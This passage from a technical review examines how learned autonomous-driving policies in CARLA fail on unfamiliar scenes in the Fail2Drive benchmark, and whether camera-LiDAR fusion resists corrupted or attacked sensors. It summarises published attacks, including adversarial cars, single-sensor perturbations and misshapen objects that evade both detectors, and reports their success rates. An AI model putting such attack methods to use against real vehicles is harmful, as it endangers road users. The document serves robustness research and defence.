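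Driving policies with access to the simulator's true state are also vulnerable. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an adversarial car by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), rewarding it for reaching a point where its path would conflict with the ego car's. They tested it against CARLA's rule-based autopilot and a driving policy trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method.

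| Driver | Town02, ordinary traffic | Town02, adversarial car | Town05, ordinary traffic | Town05, adversarial car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA autopilot | 1% | 17% | 0% | 21% |
| PPO policy | 34% | 81% | 11% | 59% |

The autopilot crashed in about a fifth of the scenarios, even though it doesn't have to recognise vehicles from sensor data. Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, but Li and colleagues don't separate them from the avoidable ones. The autopilot still did much better than the PPO policy.

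In their hand-written scenarios, the PPO policy collided on every lane-changing and vehicle-passing route but on no route of the other six types. A policy trained with another method, SAC, had no collisions in those two types but collided on every route in five of the other six. These results are rough because each type had only four routes, but they show that the choice of scenarios can reverse a comparison between two policies.

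Tailoring the search to one policy makes this problem worse. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) found that tuning a scenario generator with reinforcement learning mainly exposed one driving policy's failures and did not transfer to unseen policies. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* describes transfer between models in adversarial machine learning as well documented but partial. Its attack uses a surrogate, a network trained to imitate the policy under test, so the search can approximate the gradient through the policy's reactions. KING omits this part of the gradient. A surrogate could make it practical to search equally thoroughly against camera-only and camera-LiDAR versions of a policy, even when the original sensor rendering provides no gradients.

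## Unfamiliar objects and layouts

The adversarial cars moved in unusual ways, but they looked like the cars in the training data. A row of hay bales across the road is stationary and recorded by both the camera and the LiDAR, but the training data contains no example of the expert stopping for one. *Fail2Drive*, the benchmark of paired routes, tests policies on scenes like this.

### One hundred pairs of routes

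The routes lie in CARLA's Town13, a large map with suburbs, industrial districts and country roads. They average 219 metres, and most changed routes contain a single scenario. Developers are not allowed to train on the benchmark's scenarios or new objects, but they may start from a model trained on general images or text. Gerstenecker and colleagues wrote 17 classes of changed scene, in four groups.

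| Group | What changes | Correct response | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Harmless objects appear | Drive on as usual | Roadworks in the opposite lane, a crowd beside the road, a picture of a child on an advertisement |
| Visual, longitudinal | The reason for braking looks different | Slow down or stop | An animal instead of a pedestrian, a sticker on a stop sign, a braking car without brake lights |
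| Visual, lateral | An obstacle looks different or stands differently | Steer around it | A car parked at an odd angle, roadworks without cones, unfamiliar objects in the lane |
| Behaviour | The scene calls for an action that is rare in the training data | Usually wait or follow | A fully blocked road, a wall, pedestrians walking in the lane |

The researchers tested one trained copy of each of seven learned models, with three evaluation seeds. They also extended the rule-based expert to handle the new scenes. It succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them can be driven safely with access to the true state of the scene.

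The benchmark's combined score is the harmonic mean (HM) of the driving score (DS) and the success rate (SR):

$$HM = \frac{2 \cdot DS \cdot SR}{DS + SR}$$

On the changed routes, TransFuser++ had a driving score of 75.4 and a success rate of 61.1%, which gives a combined score (the harmonic mean) of 67.5. The ordinary average would be 68.3. The two averages differ more when one of the scores is very low. For example, a car that hits a wall once and still finishes its route has a driving score of 65 but a success rate of zero, so its harmonic mean is also zero. A combined score of zero therefore means that no run succeeded, though the car may still have made progress.

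Gerstenecker and colleagues concentrated on the four learned models that scored above 70 on the standard routes.

| Driver | Input | Standard routes | Changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | One camera and LiDAR | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 | 15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object list and road map | 86.4 | 64.8 | 25.0% |
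| Expert | True state | 96.3 | 94.6 | 1.7% |

TransFuser++ had the highest score of the seven learned models on the changed routes, and its success rate there was 4.4 percentage points higher than that of HiP-AD, which uses only cameras. This is weak evidence that LiDAR helps, because TransFuser++ was the only model with LiDAR and its relative drop was no smaller than HiP-AD's.

SimLingo is a somewhat closer match for TransFuser++. The two scored almost the same on the standard routes, and each has a single forward-facing camera. Both also learned from the same rule-based expert, according to *BLUE*, a study of language-generating driving models by Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026). SimLingo lost 18.7 points, compared with 13.3 for TransFuser++. LiDAR could explain part of this difference, but so could SimLingo's very different network, which is built around a language model.

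PlanT 2.0, the privileged planner, scored highest among the learned models on the standard routes but lower than TransFuser++ on the changed ones. It has no sensors, so sensor noise and missed detections can't explain its drop. Its object list originally left out static objects other than roadworks, and gaps like this might explain some of the drop. But PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox on one *Fail2Drive* route, so its list evidently included at least some of the new objects.

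### Which changes cause the drop

The scores differ far more between groups of scenes than between models. The table gives each model's combined score on the changed routes, with the relative change from the standard routes in brackets.

| Group | TransFuser++ | HiP-AD | SimLingo | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 82.9 (−13.7%) |
| Visual, longitudinal | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) |
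| Visual, lateral | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) |
| Behaviour | 47.2 (−43.9%) | 42.6 (−46.6%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) |

LiDAR should help most in the lateral group, where the policy must judge how far an obstacle extends into the lane and steer around it. TransFuser++ did no better there than HiP-AD, and SimLingo, which uses one camera, beat both. TransFuser++'s overall lead over both camera models comes from the other groups.

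The large drops in the behaviour group are partly due to the benchmark's design. It pairs routes that have blocked roads or pedestrians in the lane with standard routes that have no obstacle, as it does for the picture wall.

On average, the four models did best in the robustness group, where they only had to ignore harmless objects. They also coped fairly well when a familiar reason for braking looked different. Stickers and snow on stop signs did not affect three of the four models. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, and its rate of stop-sign offences rose from 6% to 33%. Results with animals varied more. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD tended to react correctly to deer and zebras, which their detectors labelled as pedestrians, and HiP-AD drew its pedestrian box around the animal's legs. Both models often misclassified or missed pigs and crocodiles.

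In another scenario, a vehicle crosses a junction without priority. The standard CARLA version always uses an emergency vehicle. Replacing it with an ordinary car noticeably increased collisions for SimLingo and PlanT 2.0, although the ordinary car was just as dangerous. PlanT 2.0 receives emergency vehicles as a separate object class, so it could have learned during training to yield based on that label alone.

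### Fully blocked roads and walls

On the fully blocked routes, trucks, vans or hay bales close the whole road, and the car must stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the obstacle. TransFuser++ had the smallest decline in combined score of the four models, 26.7%. The largest was 69.5%, for PlanT 2.0, which received the obstacles' true positions. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that PlanT 2.0 had overfitted to the exact sizes and positions of obstacles in its training data, in which the car could always get past. No training example showed that waiting is the right response to a static obstacle.

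This is the clearest case in which LiDAR may have helped, but TransFuser++ still failed to stop reliably. In one scene, it correctly detected a vehicle across the road but planned to continue at full speed, and it hit the vehicle. The failure occurred between the detection and the planned path.

The wall scenario also closes the road. In four of five cases, the wall shows a full-size photograph of a road, and in the fifth it has a brick pattern. Every model's score fell from about 100 to zero. In one run, SimLingo tried to change lanes around the wall and crashed. In another, it planned a path along the photographed road and correctly identified a vehicle in the photograph.

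The photograph doesn't affect the LiDAR, so the wall should appear in the top-down grid as a line of points across the road. TransFuser++ neither detected the wall nor reacted to it. The photograph may have overridden the LiDAR data inside the network, but that probably isn't the full explanation. The combined score of zero means that every run failed, including those with the brick wall, where there was no pictured road to follow. The network may never have learned to stop for a continuous line of laser points across the road.

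The models failed in a related way when pedestrians walked in the lane. The car should follow them slowly or overtake safely, but the models often drove too close and hit them when they paused. SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of cases. It planned to slow down, but the text it generated often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there, which suggests it was applying its training on following vehicles to pedestrians.

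### Detecting an object and acting on it

To avoid an obstacle, a camera-LiDAR policy has to record it, represent it correctly inside the network, and change the planned path in response. *Fail2Drive* includes examples of TransFuser++ failing at different steps.

| Scene | Sensor data | Detected box | Planned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle blocking the whole road | Obstacle visible | Correct | Drives on at full speed |
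| Unfamiliar objects in the lane | Obstacle clear in both sensors | None | Hits the obstacle |
| Car parked at an odd angle | Car visible | Wrong angle | Avoids the car in some runs |

The second row comes from the hardest scenario in the lateral group, in which various large objects stand in the lane. TransFuser++ scored 22.8 on these routes, and the other three models scored between 11.4 and 11.9. LiDAR may account for this lead, but 22.8 is still very low for a policy that measures the obstacle directly. The objects' surface appearance is probably not the main problem, because many of them come from the same source as CARLA's original objects.

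The car's collision with the obstacle is stronger evidence than the missing box that the network didn't use the LiDAR data properly. The detector learns a fixed set of object classes, so it may have no suitable label for a pile of furniture even if the network's internal features contain its shape. The policy can also plan without the boxes, which are an auxiliary output.

TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often predicted that parked cars stood at the angle CARLA normally uses, whatever their real angle. TransFuser++ sometimes steered around the cars anyway. A policy can also crash when its predicted bounding box is correct, so the detector's output is a poor predictor of how the policy will drive.

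Two later systems provide indirect evidence about how much each stage contributes. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds separate programs to AutoMoT, a driving model that uses the camera-LiDAR features of TransFuser++. These programs choose manoeuvres and check clearances, and the weights of the driving model and its perception network stay unchanged. Before any development on *Fail2Drive* routes, the programs raised AutoMoT's success rate from 64% to 82%, averaged over standard and changed routes. Many of the failures were therefore avoidable with the existing sensors and perception network. The gain doesn't show that AutoMoT had represented every obstacle, because the added programs also read the laser points directly and use a vision-language model to suggest manoeuvres.

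*AutoAgent0* (2026), which describes another supervisory system, also suggests a gap in detection. The system's developers started with the detector from BridgeDrive, a policy built on TransFuser v6, and added separately trained modules for *Fail2Drive* to detect pedestrians and static obstacles.

### Shortcut learning

Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute most of the failures to shortcut learning. A model learns a shortcut when it bases its answer on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason for it. The shortcut works as long as the two occur together.

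In CARLA's standard roadworks scene, for example, a warning sign and the traffic cones behind it block the lane. Because the sign, the cones and the blocked lane always occur together in training, a policy could copy the expert perfectly by following any of at least three different rules.

| Scene | "Swerve if there are cones" | "Swerve if there is a sign" | "Swerve if the lane is blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|
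| Standard roadworks | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |
| Cones removed, sign still in the lane | Drive on | Swerve | Swerve |
| Sign removed, cones still in the lane | Swerve | Drive on | Swerve |
| All of it moved to the opposite lane | Swerve | Swerve | Drive on |

Only the last rule is safe in all four scenes, but training on the standard scene does not favor it, because all three rules give the same waypoint loss there. Researchers have to separate the cues to find out which rule a model has learned.

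In the *PlanT 2.0* paper (November 2025), Gerstenecker and colleagues did this by editing the planner's object list, which is much easier than editing a camera image and a LiDAR scan to match. The edits showed that PlanT 2.0 had learned the first rule in the table. When they moved a roadworks obstacle to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if the obstacle were in its own lane. The path also changed when they moved the obstacle off the road to the right. When they removed the cones and left the main warning sign in the lane, the planned path went straight through the sign.

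These edits tested the planned path in individual scenes, but the car did not drive that path. *Fail2Drive* later confirmed the finding in closed-loop driving. With only the large warning sign left in the lane, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero. Its swerve around the mailbox is also consistent with the finding, because the mailbox stood on the centre line, about where a cone would stand at a standard construction site.

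TransFuser++ appears to have learned a different shortcut from the same kind of scene. Removing the main warning sign cut its score from 33.2 to zero. This result is less certain than the one for PlanT 2.0 because the starting score was low and a single variant covers only a few routes. SimLingo, which has no LiDAR, lost much less on the altered construction sites, falling from 75.7 to 56.1. Gerstenecker and colleagues infer that TransFuser++ had overfitted to the pattern that CARLA's roadworks make in the LiDAR scan. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways, and TransFuser++ could equally have relied on the sign in its camera image. Removing the sign from one sensor at a time would show which input mattered.

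If the inference is right, a second sensor can help only so much with unfamiliar objects. LiDAR gives the network the information it needs to learn the blocked-lane rule, but it also adds another pattern that always accompanies standard roadworks, and so another possible shortcut. The training scenes determine whether the rule or the shortcut reduces training error more, and adding a sensor doesn't make those scenes more varied.

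### Shortcuts in distance, angle and timing

A planner can also learn shortcuts from how the expert drives. When an obstacle blocks the lane, CARLA's expert changes lanes in nearly the same way every time, and only a few scenarios call for a lane change. Gerstenecker and colleagues placed PlanT 2.0 at different distances from a roadworks obstacle. At moderate distances, it planned a correct path. Closer in, the car needed to turn more sharply, but the planned path was no steeper and ran into the obstacle. The planner had memorised the shape of the expert's lane change instead of working out a path from the free space.

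The model also used the car's angle as a shortcut for judging whether the road was clear. The expert pulls out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is clear, so in the training data, a car that has begun to turn nearly always has a clear road. The researchers took four scenes in which oncoming traffic made it unsafe to pull out and rotated the car by hand. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped from a waiting speed to a normal driving speed in all four, although the oncoming cars were still there. The training data already included slightly shifted and rotated positions to discourage this dependence, but this only reduced it.

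PlanT 2.0 learned a third shortcut in a scenario where a parked car pulls out in front of it. The arrangement of parked cars is unique to that scenario, so the planner learned to slow down before anything had moved. In CARLA, the parked car's release depends on the approaching car's speed, and braking early delays it. PlanT 2.0 can then get closer to the still-parked car than the expert ever did. In the scene the researchers examined, the planner slowed down correctly until it was 6 metres away, but at shorter distances it planned to drive into the parked car's path at 36 kilometres per hour.

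Much of this doesn't show up in ordinary benchmark scores. PlanT 2.0 scored 93.3 on Bench2Drive without its road map and 92.4 with it, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest that CARLA's scenarios are so uniform that a policy can often solve them without any awareness of its surroundings. A high score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show that a policy has learned what an obstacle is.

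The researchers also expect most of these findings to carry over to sensor-based policies in CARLA, because the causes lie in the training data and the expert. The roadworks results for TransFuser++ support this for one type of scene. *Fail2Drive* has no equivalent test of distance, angle or timing for TransFuser++. The researchers limit their claims to simulation.

### Newer models on the same routes

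Ling and colleagues collected *Fail2Drive* results for several newer models, including TransFuser v6, which Nguyen and colleagues designed to narrow the gap between the information available to the expert and to the policy. Ling and colleagues' table also lists the benchmark's TransFuser++ as the 2024 update.

| Model | Sensors | Standard routes | Changed routes | Relative drop | Success rate, changed routes |
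|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser v6 | Camera, LiDAR and radar | 91.7 | 74.8 | 18.4% | 70.7% |
| BridgeDrive | Cameras, LiDAR and radar | 93.3 | 78.3 | 16.0% | 75.0% |
| BevAD | Six cameras | 85.3 | 74.9 | 12.2% | 68.7% |
| AlignDrive | Cameras only | 75.2 | 65.5 | 12.9% | 62.7% |
| BLUE, based on SimLingo | One camera | 84.8 | 65.6 | 22.7% | 59.0% |

TransFuser v6 scored about 11 points higher than TransFuser++ on the standard routes and seven points higher on the changed ones, but its relative drop was slightly larger. The effect of the changes looks even worse when measured by failures, because v6 failed on 6.7% of the standard routes and 29.3% of the changed ones.

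These results also weaken the case for LiDAR. BevAD, which uses only cameras, matched TransFuser v6 on the changed routes and had a smaller relative drop. BridgeDrive scored highest, 3.5 points above v6, but it has the same sensor backbone and a different planner, so its lead doesn't come from an extra sensor. None of these comparisons includes a TransFuser trained without LiDAR, which would be the fair test of what LiDAR adds.

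Training can change scores by more than the gap between these sensor set-ups. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports that further training raised SimLingo's score in the behaviour group from 31.2 to 62.0, compared with 47.2 for TransFuser++, which uses LiDAR. The same training lowered SimLingo's robustness score from 86.8 to 80.7.

### When policies stop, and for what

*Fail2Drive* compares two versions of each scene, so it can't show how a policy's response changes as an obstacle takes up more of the road. Bulat and colleagues tested this with two parked cars, narrowing the gap in 12 steps from 3.64 metres to zero. Four of the 12 gaps were too narrow to pass safely, and each policy faced each of them three times.

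| Policy | Sensors | Stopped at gaps that were too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 12 of 12 runs |
| TransFuser v6 | Camera, LiDAR and radar | 12 of 12 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 11 of 12 |
| PlanT 2.0, best of three trained copies | True object list and road map | 3 of 12 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 0 of 12 |
| BridgeDrive | Cameras, LiDAR and radar | 0 of 12 |

Both TransFuser versions always stopped for a gap they couldn't fit through. HiP-AD, which has no LiDAR, stopped in all but one run. BridgeDrive never stopped, even though it has the same kinds of sensor as v6 and uses a version of v6's backbone. In one run it pushed a parked car 55 metres down the road. LiDAR is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a policy to stop for such a gap.

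TransFuser v6's perfect record is partly due to general caution, since it also did not drive through in eight of 24 runs in which the gap was wide enough.

In another test, Bulat and colleagues kept the geometry fixed and changed only the object. They placed 14 different objects so that each stuck out half a metre into the lane, leaving about 8 metres of road free. TransFuser v6 passed 12 of the objects in every run, but did not pass a vending machine and a plastic chair in two of three runs each. TransFuser++ passed all 14 in every run. Four failures to pass in 42 runs are too few to show that v6 responds to the object's identity, as Bulat and colleagues acknowledge, though a shortcut would produce this result.

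The evidence was stronger when the roadside was cluttered. With a vending machine and two waste bins at the edge of an otherwise open road, v6 did not pass in 20 of 36 runs, including some where nothing stuck out into the lane. It passed cleanly in every run only when the objects stuck out the furthest, the opposite of what a policy measuring free space would do. TransFuser++ again passed every time.

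When the vending machine stood in a narrower road and took up part of the lane, v6 drove into it in all 36 runs. TransFuser++ hit it in three, passed it cleanly in eight and stopped in the other 25. The newer v6 scores better on every general benchmark and has radar in addition to LiDAR, yet it also did not pass a vending machine that was out of its way.

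## When a second sensor protects against a corrupted one

In the tests with unfamiliar objects, every sensor worked properly, and policies with both a camera and a LiDAR crashed anyway. A second sensor has a clearer purpose when the first stops reporting the scene correctly, for example when dirt covers the camera lens or an attacker sends false laser pulses to the LiDAR. The argument that it will protect the car has three premises:

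1. The two sensors rarely fail at the same time, because different things disturb them.
2. When one sensor is wrong, the network relies on the other.
3. The planned path then follows the correct information.

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes sensor fusion as a widely recognised general defence against attacks on perception. The paper points out that it assumes an attacker can't deceive every sensor at once, which is a version of the first premise. The second premise usually goes unstated and is at least as fragile.

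### What two simple rules would achieve

Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss 10% of obstacles, independently. A car that brakes if either sensor detects an obstacle fails only when both miss it, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. A car that brakes only if both detect it succeeds in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and fails in 19%, which is worse than the 10% failure rate of a car with one sensor.

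Now suppose an attack makes the camera miss everything. The "either" rule then misses only the 10% that the LiDAR misses, while the "both" rule misses 100%.

False alarms weaken the case for the "either" rule. Suppose each sensor also reports an obstacle on an empty road 1% of the time, and an attacker can make the LiDAR report one constantly.

| Situation | Brake if either detects an obstacle | Brake only if both do |
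|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead, both sensors working | Misses 1% | Misses 19% |
| Obstacle ahead, camera deceived | Misses 10% | Misses 100% |
| Empty road, both sensors working | Brakes falsely 2% of the time | Brakes falsely 0.01% of the time |
| Empty road, LiDAR reports a false obstacle | Brakes falsely 100% of the time | Brakes falsely 1% of the time |

A second sensor helps against either missed obstacles or false ones, but not both, depending on which of the two rules the system uses when the sensors disagree.

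The figures also depend heavily on the two sensors missing obstacles independently. If the camera also misses half of the obstacles that the LiDAR misses, the "either" rule fails in 5% of cases instead of 1%. If the two sensors always miss the same obstacles, it fails in 10% of cases, the same rate as a single sensor.

A learned fusion model isn't designed to follow either rule. TransFuser, for example, merges the two sensors' features without first making a separate yes-or-no decision for each sensor. Its behaviour when the sensor readings conflict depends on weights learned mostly or entirely from readings that agreed.

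### Equal accuracy on clean data, unequal reliance

Two networks can be equally accurate with working sensors and respond very differently when one fails. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, showed this with a model simple enough to solve by hand. The correct answer $y$ depends on a quantity that only the camera records ($z_1$), one that only the LiDAR records ($z_2$) and one that both record ($z_3$):

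$$y = \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \beta_3 z_3$$

The fusion model receives two copies of $z_3$, one from each sensor, and multiplies them by weights $g_1$ and $g_2$. On clean data, it gives the right answer whenever $g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3$, however it divides the weight between the sensors.

The division matters when one sensor is noisy. With $\beta_1 = 3$, $\beta_2 = 1$ and $\beta_3 = 4$, adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to each reading from one sensor gives an expected squared error of $3^2 + g_1^2$ if that sensor is the camera and $1^2 + g_2^2$ if it is the LiDAR.

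| Weight on the camera's copy | Weight on the LiDAR's copy | Error, clean data | Error, noisy camera | Error, noisy LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 13 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 17 |

Clean data can't distinguish these four models. Ordinary least-squares fitting picks the even split, and so does training with noise in both sensors at once. Kim and Ghosh instead minimise the worse of the two single-sensor errors. For a camera input $x_C$ and a LiDAR input $x_L$, with added noise $\epsilon_C$ or $\epsilon_L$, this objective is

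$$\max\left\{\mathcal{L}\big(y, f(x_C + \epsilon_C,\, x_L)\big),\ \mathcal{L}\big(y, f(x_C,\, x_L + \epsilon_L)\big)\right\}$$

where $f$ is the fusion model and $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss. In the example, the objective selects weights of 1 and 3. The camera already contributes more information of its own, so the best model leans on the LiDAR for what they share. Even then, a noisy camera causes an error of 10, and 9 of that comes from the quantity that the LiDAR doesn't record. The colour of a traffic light is a real example of such a quantity, and no way of combining a camera with a LiDAR can recover it if the camera fails.

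Kim and Ghosh then tested AVOD, a network that detects cars in three dimensions from a camera image and a top-down LiDAR grid. They used KITTI, a dataset of recorded drives, and added random noise to the pixel values or to the coordinates of the laser points. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding every car without reporting false ones. These are the results for cars of moderate difficulty:

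| Training | Both sensors clean | Noise in the more damaging sensor | Gap between the two noisy cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 72.7 | 41.8 | 22.4 |
| Noise in both sensors at once | 66.7 | 52.7 | 12.7 |
| Noise in one sensor, using the worse case | 67.1 | 62.1 | 3.4 |

The network trained on clean data lost 31 points when one sensor was noisy, even though the other sensor was working. Training on the worse case recovered 20 of those points with the same architecture and noise, so much of the original loss came from what the network had learned rather than from information the noise had destroyed. This doesn't prove that the retrained network switched to the healthy sensor, because the training updated every part of the network and may also have taught it to filter out this particular noise.

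How a network joins its branches also affects how well it handles a corrupted sensor. AVOD averages camera and LiDAR features entry by entry. When Kim and Ghosh replaced the average with a layer that learns which features to mix, the network trained on clean data scored 54.0 under noise instead of 41.8, although its clean score fell from 72.7 to 67.7. The 2022 TransFuser also ends by adding its two branches entry by entry, so it might share some of AVOD's weakness, but it first applies four rounds of attention, which AVOD lacks.

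### When one sensor does most of the work

More recent evidence of lopsided reliance comes from networks that combine a camera with radar. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on nuScenes, another dataset of recorded drives. Two of the networks detect objects and three estimate the distance to each point in the image. The researchers corrupted one sensor at a time, using eight kinds of image distortion and three kinds of radar error, and did not need to know the networks' weights.

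The table compares the strongest Gaussian blur with the removal of 70% of the radar points. For some networks, the clean scores differ slightly between the two sets of tests, so each change should be judged against the clean score from the same set.

| Network | Measure | Camera blurred | Radar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection precision (higher is better) | 0.363 to 0.272 | 0.380 to 0.370 |
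| CRN | Detection precision (higher is better) | 0.473 to 0.353 | 0.575 to 0.559 |
| Cam&mmWave | Average depth error (lower is better) | 2.04 to 10.53 | 2.04 to 2.09 |
| DORN | Average depth error (lower is better) | 2.38 to 4.68 | 2.26 to 2.31 |

Blurring the camera images reduced the two detectors' precision by about a quarter, while removing most of the radar data reduced it by about 3%. Blur increased Cam&mmWave's depth error fivefold, but removing the radar points hardly changed it.

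Zhou and colleagues attribute this difference to the networks' dependence on the camera, which supplies a dense image, while radar supplies a few scattered points. The detectors typically propose objects from the image first and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This removes many false radar points, but it also discards points that mark a real car if the detector found no car in the blurred image.

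This means that a small drop in performance after losing a sensor is ambiguous. The other sensor may have taken over, or the network may not have been using the lost one much. A network that ignored radar would pass every test that corrupted or removed radar, but it would get no help from radar when its camera failed. Researchers therefore have to corrupt each sensor in turn before they can call a network robust.

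The comparison is imperfect because nobody knows how much blur is equivalent to losing 70% of the radar points. But depth errors of 200% in the radar data lowered CRN's precision by only 8%, so the asymmetry doesn't depend on one mild radar test. It is less clear whether the asymmetry extends to LiDAR, because a LiDAR scan is much denser than a radar scan and probably more useful to a network.

### One bad input against two good ones

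Blur and random noise are accidents. An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker chooses, within a size limit, to cause the largest possible error. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, define the single-sensor version for a model $f$ with several inputs. The attacker changes input $x_i$ and leaves all the others, $\mathbf{x}_{-i}$, alone:

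$$\delta^{(i)} = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i + \delta,\, \mathbf{x}_{-i}),\, y\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. Unlike in Kim and Ghosh's objective, the attacker optimises the disturbance instead of drawing it at random.

In one of their three tests, Yang and colleagues trained networks to detect objects in KITTI from a camera image, a depth map from the LiDAR and a second depth map calculated from a pair of cameras. The attacker could change each value by up to one sixteenth of its range. For comparison, they also trained networks that never received the attacked input. The scores are average precision for cars.

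| Attacked input | Standard fusion | Fusion of the two other inputs only | Fusion with odd-one-out defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | | 90.6 |
| Camera image | 14.3 | 90.4 | 85.1 |
| LiDAR depth map | 1.6 | 93.2 | 87.8 |
| Camera-pair depth map | 3.6 | 92.8 | 89.8 |

This is the most direct evidence against the second premise, because the fusion network failed to use redundancy that was present in the data. It received both clean inputs, which contained enough information to score above 90, but it scored between 2 and 14.

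Averaging the outputs of three separate networks, a form of voting, failed as badly, with scores between 3 and 13. Averaging doesn't limit how far one network can pull down the result. If two networks give a car a score of +2 and the attacked one gives it −10, the average is −2 and the system misses the car, whereas an "either" rule would have kept it.

The attacks in the table assume complete knowledge of the network, but attacks can succeed without it. Yang and colleagues also succeeded with attacks designed against a single-input network, without knowing how the target model combined its inputs or what the other inputs contained.

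Their defence adds a small network that compares the features from the three inputs and estimates the probability that each one is inconsistent with the other two, plus the probability that all three are clean. The model uses these probabilities to weight four versions of the fusion step, three that each leave out one input and one that uses them all. On KITTI, the comparison network was correct in 94% to 98% of cases, against attacks that took this defence into account.

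TransFuser could not adopt this design unchanged because it has only two inputs, a camera and a LiDAR. With three inputs, two that agree can outvote the third, but when only two disagree, there is no way to tell from the disagreement alone which is wrong. The third input in this experiment is also not fully independent, since it is a depth map calculated from camera images. Dirt or glare on a real camera could spoil both the image and the depth map, and these two faulty inputs could then outvote the LiDAR. Yang and colleagues limit their claims to digital attacks on one of at least three inputs.

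Comparison also works only where the inputs overlap. In another of their tests, on recognising kitchen activities from images, motion and sound, the inputs had less in common, and the comparison network recognised clean data as clean in only 67% of cases, against 96% on KITTI. Camera and LiDAR data can be compared for a parked lorry, which both sensors register, but not for a lane marking that the LiDAR barely records.

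### One object that deceives both sensors

The first premise is most plausible for sensor perturbations, since a smear on the camera lens doesn't affect the LiDAR. A single content perturbation, however, can affect both sensors.

Cao and colleagues studied this possibility by searching for slightly misshapen versions of ordinary objects that both the camera's detector and the LiDAR's detector would miss. They targeted two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware, which run a separate detector for each sensor and combine the results by fixed rules. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detectors.

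The researchers inserted a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car into 100 recorded scenes each. They counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object, so every success also defeats the "either" rule, which needs only one detector to see it. The attack succeeded in at least 91% of scenes for every object and every combination of detectors, and in all 100 for the cone and the bench.

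Random dents of a similar size made both detectors miss the cone in only 8% of scenes, while an attacker searching for joint failures found them almost every time. This suggests that the assumption of independent failures is more reasonable for accidental damage than for deliberate attacks. A miss rate measured on ordinary objects is therefore a poor guide to how often an attacker could defeat both detectors.

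The researchers also tested the effect on driving in a simulator. Apollo drove towards the altered cone at 30 kilometres per hour and hit it in all 100 runs, but stopped every time in 100 runs with a normal cone. The physical evidence is more limited. Using recordings of a printed cone, about one seventh of full size, from a real LiDAR and a phone camera, both detectors missed it at 18 of 20 positions, compared with one missed detection of the normal cone. Cao and colleagues did not test the whole attack on a real car.

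The main limitation in applying this result to TransFuser is that the attack targeted fusion by fixed rules, whereas TransFuser learns its fusion. Cao and colleagues left learned fusion for future work. They argue that their method would apply to it, but their success rates don't measure how well it would work.

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked MMF, a learned detector that projects camera features into three-dimensional space and merges them with LiDAR features. The attack places an object on a car's roof to make the detector miss the car or report cars that aren't there. They optimised one object for all the cars in a dataset, with full knowledge of the detector, and inserted it digitally into both the images and the LiDAR scans.

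They could also aim the optimisation at one branch of the network while the object still appeared to both sensors, which helps locate the weakness. The table gives the share of attacks that hid the car or created a false one. XENITH is a larger dataset recorded in North American cities.

| Detector | What the attack aimed at | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 33.2% | 32.6% |
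| Camera and LiDAR | Nothing (random object) | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR branch | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Camera branch | 28.4% | 49.6% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Both branches | 34.7% | 49.8% |

Adding a camera helped protect the detector against an attack on its LiDAR branch. On KITTI, that attack did little better than a random object. But an attacker can choose the weaker branch, which was the camera. So the fusion detector was about as vulnerable as the LiDAR-only detector on KITTI, and considerably more vulnerable on XENITH.

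Some of the false cars appeared far from the altered one because of how the detector matches pixels to laser points. Two objects that are next to each other in an image can be 50 metres apart on the road, so a matching error of a few pixels can attach the camera's corrupted features to laser points far behind the car. TransFuser learns its links between image and ground from data instead of calculating them, so it may not make this error.

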